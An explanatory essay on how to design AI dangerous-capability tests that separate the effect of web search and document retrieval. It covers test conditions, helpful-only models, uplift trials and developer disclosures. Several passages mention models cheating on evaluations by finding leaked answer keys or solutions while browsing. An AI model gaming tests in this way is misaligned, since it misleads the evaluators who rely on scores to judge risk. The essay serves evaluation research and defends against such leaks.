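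A test of what a product can provide should keep its questions and answer key private while the scientific sources stay public. SecureBio's set of 350 virology questions partly meets this description. The questions are unpublished, and OpenAI reports that browsing helped its deep research system by finding useful information, without giving it access to earlier solutions.

Some documents are harder to classify, such as the original protocol in ProtocolQA, which works much like an answer key. A real person who had miscopied a protocol could also look up the original, so a tester studying that problem should leave it available. But someone who followed the published protocol correctly and still failed has no corrected version to find, and the tester should block the original if the test is meant to represent that problem.

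Blocking can also remove too much. When Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss on hacking challenges, they had o3 search repeatedly for websites that hosted a solution or a challenge's source code. They blocked those sites, along with most pages that named a challenge or contained its secret string. They saw no cheating, but the blocked sites may also teach general techniques, which could be one reason browsing rarely turned up anything useful.

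### Asking the same questions in different conditions

A good design starts with the claim the tester wants to make, because claims about a model's weights, about a product and about uplift need different tests.

Experts then write new questions based on published sources and keep the questions private. The model answers all of them in each of four conditions.

| Condition | What the model receives | What the score measures |
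|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | The question | Recall and reasoning |
| Open-book | The question and a document containing the answer | Reading and reasoning |
| Live search in a fixed collection | The question and a search tool for a saved set of documents | Searching when the answer is certain to be available |
| Live search on the web | The question and an ordinary web search tool | Searching as a user's system would |

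Runs with and without retrieval should be the same in every other way, including the model, time limit and number of attempts, because any other difference could also affect the scores. In its hacking tests, OpenAI adjusted the settings and tools of one version of deep research to improve its results without browsing, but not for the runs with browsing. This is reasonable when looking for the model's best performance, but it means the difference between the two scores doesn't measure the effect of search alone.

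The main runs should use a helpful-only model. The tester can then repeat them with the released model and report how often it refuses. Both are necessary to separate what a model can do from what it refuses to do, as OpenAI's results on long-form questions about biological threats show. Without browsing, a research version of deep research that lacked the final safety training scored above 20% at every stage, while the released version scored 0% on the physical stages because it refused.

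To support a claim about uplift, a test should give people with and without the model the same tasks and equal time to search. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the model alone, and people with the model. Comparing the last two shows whether people improve on the model's answers or just pass them on. The researchers also advise deciding in advance which tools, including retrieval, the model will have, and varying them where possible.

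To isolate the effect of retrieval, a trial needs another group whose members have a web browser and the same model without its search tool. All groups should also have the same access to paid journals. If only the model can read paywalled papers, the trial measures the value of a subscription as well as that of the model.

The tester should also group the results by how rare each source is, because an average can hide a large gain on obscure facts. Commercial training data is rarely public, so researchers can instead estimate how many papers and web pages state each fact, counting copies of the same page separately from independent sources if possible.

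Finally, someone has to inspect the search logs. Han and colleagues recommend checking automatically for exact copies of test questions in retrieved pages and for websites with no legitimate bearing on the task. Language models and human reviewers can then look for less obvious leaks. The logs also show whether an honest search failed because the model never retrieved the right paper or because it retrieved that paper but relied on another.

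### A worked example

Suppose a helpful-only model takes such a test with 100 questions. Half the answers appear in many sources, and the other half appear in only one paper each. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Questions | Closed-book | Open-book | Fixed collection | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 20% | 80% | 70% | 55% |
| 50 with common sources | 36% | 80% | 78% | 74% |
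| 50 with a single source | 4% | 80% | 62% | 36% |

Giving the model the right documents could add 60 percentage points to its closed-book score. Web search adds 35 of those points, and the model misses the other 25 because it doesn't find the right document or doesn't select it from the results. The model answers another 20 questions incorrectly even with the document in its input, so better searching alone wouldn't fix them.

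The fixed collection helps explain the lost 25 points. About 10 are lost even when the right document is certain to be in the collection, which points to poor queries or poor selection. The other 15 are lost only on the open web, where the document may be behind a paywall or hard to find among irrelevant results.

The earlier formula for accuracy with retrieval also implies that the model found and selected the right document about 58% of the time (35 ÷ 60), if a failed search leaves its memory unaffected. The tester can compare this estimate with the logs. If the logs show that the right document was among the search results for 75% of questions, the model must often have failed to use it when it was available.

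Web search adds 38 of a possible 44 points on questions about common facts, and 32 of a possible 76 on questions about rare facts, which appear in a single source. A better search tool could add up to 44 more points on the rare facts, but only 6 on the common ones.

Which score matters most depends on the decision, but a company should not rely on the 20% whether it controls its product or is about to publish a model's weights. In the first case, it might give most weight to the 55% from web search, together with the released model's refusal rate. In the second, it should pay more attention to the 80%, because outsiders can build better search tools or supply documents themselves.

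The sample size matters too. If web search corrects 40 wrong answers on a 100-question test and makes 5 right ones wrong, the 35-point gain has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points either way. With only ten questions, the margin would be more than three times as wide. Published margins can be narrower. OpenAI calculates its margins from repeated attempts at a fixed set of questions, and it notes that this can understate the uncertainty for small sets because it leaves out differences between questions.

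### What the design costs

The web changes, so the same live-search test can give a different result a month later. Using a fixed collection of documents makes a test repeatable, and saving every retrieved page lets others check the test. Testers also need to record the product's version and settings. Even a developer can get these wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's results on HealthBench, a health benchmark, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs.

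Live search can also make a private test less useful over time by leaking its questions. Each query may send part of a question to an outside search company, and published logs can spread the questions further. Han and colleagues released their complete logs so that others could audit them, but they warn that sharing logs can leak test material. For hazard-related questions, showing the logs only to a trusted outside reviewer would be safer.

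Testing 100 questions in four conditions, on both a helpful-only model and the released one, takes 800 runs. Repeating each run ten times to measure random variation takes 8,000, and many of those involve long searches. Writing private questions and finding the documents that answer them also takes experts' time.

Trials with people are slower still, often taking months to plan, run and analyze. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using data from past trials to predict uplift (*U*) from a new model's benchmark scores:

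*U* ≈ β₁ × score₁ + β₂ × score₂ + … + βₙ × scoreₙ

Each β measures how strongly a benchmark predicts uplift. Developers could then save human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift crosses a threshold. But if all the benchmarks were closed-book, the prediction would stay the same when a developer improved only the search tool, so the formula would need at least one live-search score.

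A fixed document collection for a hazard-related test is a security risk because anyone who steals it can skip much of the searching for the most relevant papers on a dangerous subject, even if each paper is public. The answer key increases the risk because it shows which passages matter. Testers can reduce the risk by using hazard-proxy questions, limiting the collection's size and keeping it on secure computers.

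Test designers could also build most of the test from harmless subjects with equally obscure sources. Searching for a rare fact about moss involves many of the same steps as searching for one about a pathogen, though refusals and access to papers may differ. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking such stand-ins by testing whether performance on one task predicts performance on similar tasks. They give an *R*² above 0.25 as an example of strong enough prediction, which would leave up to three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

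Some information is off limits to testers. OpenAI used no classified US information in its tests on radiological and nuclear weapons, and says that this limits its ability to assess certain steps. An open-book test with only public documents can't show how a model would perform with classified ones.

### What developers disclose

Developers already use parts of this design. The table lists conditions that they have described in public reports.

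| System and date | Conditions described |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research, February 2025 | Several biology and hacking tests with and without browsing, and results for versions with and without the final safety training |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Several biology tests on a helpful-only version with browsing, and hacking tests without browsing |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | A general knowledge exam with tools, checked for cheating |
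| Meta's CWM, May 2026 | Literature questions from memory and with search in a fixed collection, and WMDP from memory |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | A helpful-only model's ability to run an influence campaign, separately from the released model's refusals |

OpenAI's comparisons for deep research and Meta's literature test are the most useful for judging the effect of retrieval, because they include runs with and without it. Neither has an open-book condition, in which the model is given the relevant documents, so readers can't tell from the scores whether a model failed to find a document or failed to use it.

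OpenAI handled search differently within its assessment of ChatGPT agent. For hacking, it reported results from runs without browsing, so that the agent couldn't look up solutions. It also turned browsing off in its larger tests, in which models attack a simulated computer network. These results measure hacking skill more cleanly, but the agent can browse when people use it. In biology, where more of the tests were unpublished, OpenAI often left browsing on.

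In its cybersecurity tests, Meta gave models only basic tools for running commands and code, and it warns that this may underestimate what they could do with a richer set-up, including retrieval. Meta also did not retrain CWM to increase its harmful abilities, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption doesn't justify leaving retrieval out, since adding a search tool takes much less expertise than retraining a model.

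For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that a helpful-only version remained well below the ability needed to run an influence campaign on its own, while the released version continued to refuse. The model's safety on this test therefore did not depend on its refusals alone. Reporting ability and refusals separately would also make biological test results easier to interpret, particularly for systems with search.

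In an older Google test, according to Vaccaro and colleagues, experts judged whether early Gemini systems could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The experts graded the answers but didn't use the system to complete a task. Such a test can reveal accurate and dangerous answers, but it can't show what someone could have done with a search engine instead.

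These details matter more with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists online research among the model's intended uses and reports targeted testing of its biology and cybersecurity capabilities. Any score for a model of this type should come with a one-line statement of whether search was on, which websites were blocked, and whether the model was helpful-only.

### What "lower bound" means

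OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on a model's potential capabilities. It tries to test the worst known case, but notes that better prompts, further training, longer runs or different supporting software could bring out abilities it didn't observe.

This is a sensible warning, but readers can't tell from a lower bound how far above it the true value might be. In the worked example, 20% and 55% are both lower bounds on what the model can do with documents, yet they would probably lead to different decisions.

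A model can score above its real ability by copying from a leaked answer key or using clues in multiple-choice options, so some scores aren't lower bounds on ability.

OpenAI handled this uncertainty well in its hacking tests of deep research. It compared its most generous result, which included contaminated attempts, with its threshold for high risk. That result was below the threshold, so the rating didn't depend on how much of the score came from leaks. If the generous result had been above the threshold and the corrected one below it, OpenAI would have needed new, private challenges to decide the rating.

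### Legal duties, official advice and company promises

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate those models using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to drawing out a model's abilities effectively during testing, and to testing it with tools and supporting software that match what they expect people to use with it. For a model that will be sold with web search, this suggests testing with search, but the code does not require separate closed-book, open-book and live-search runs.

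In January 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the second public draft of AI 800-1, its guidance on managing misuse risk, which recommends practices for measuring that risk. The guidance is voluntary, so a developer that tests a model only without document retrieval doesn't break a legal rule by departing from it.

Developers write the promises in their frameworks and can revise them. Vaccaro and colleagues quote several. OpenAI says it will track whether models "provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating biological threats. Anthropic says it will identify whether they "significantly help" people deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google promises to track assistance with "high impact cyber attacks".

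These phrases describe outcomes but don't specify the test conditions. "Counterfactual" implies a comparison with what people could do without the model, and a search engine is an obvious part of that comparison. But the phrases don't specify whether the model should have a search tool too. Vaccaro and colleagues found that companies implement such promises with different tasks, grading criteria and reporting methods, which prevents meaningful comparison between them.

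Under these frameworks, the choice of test conditions can affect whether a model may be released. When OpenAI tested deep research, its rules allowed it to release only models rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards. Its internal Safety Advisory Group set the rating after reviewing test results that OpenAI treated as indicators of risk. If a score near a threshold came from a closed-book test, the group would need to know how much search could add before deciding which side of the threshold the product belonged on.
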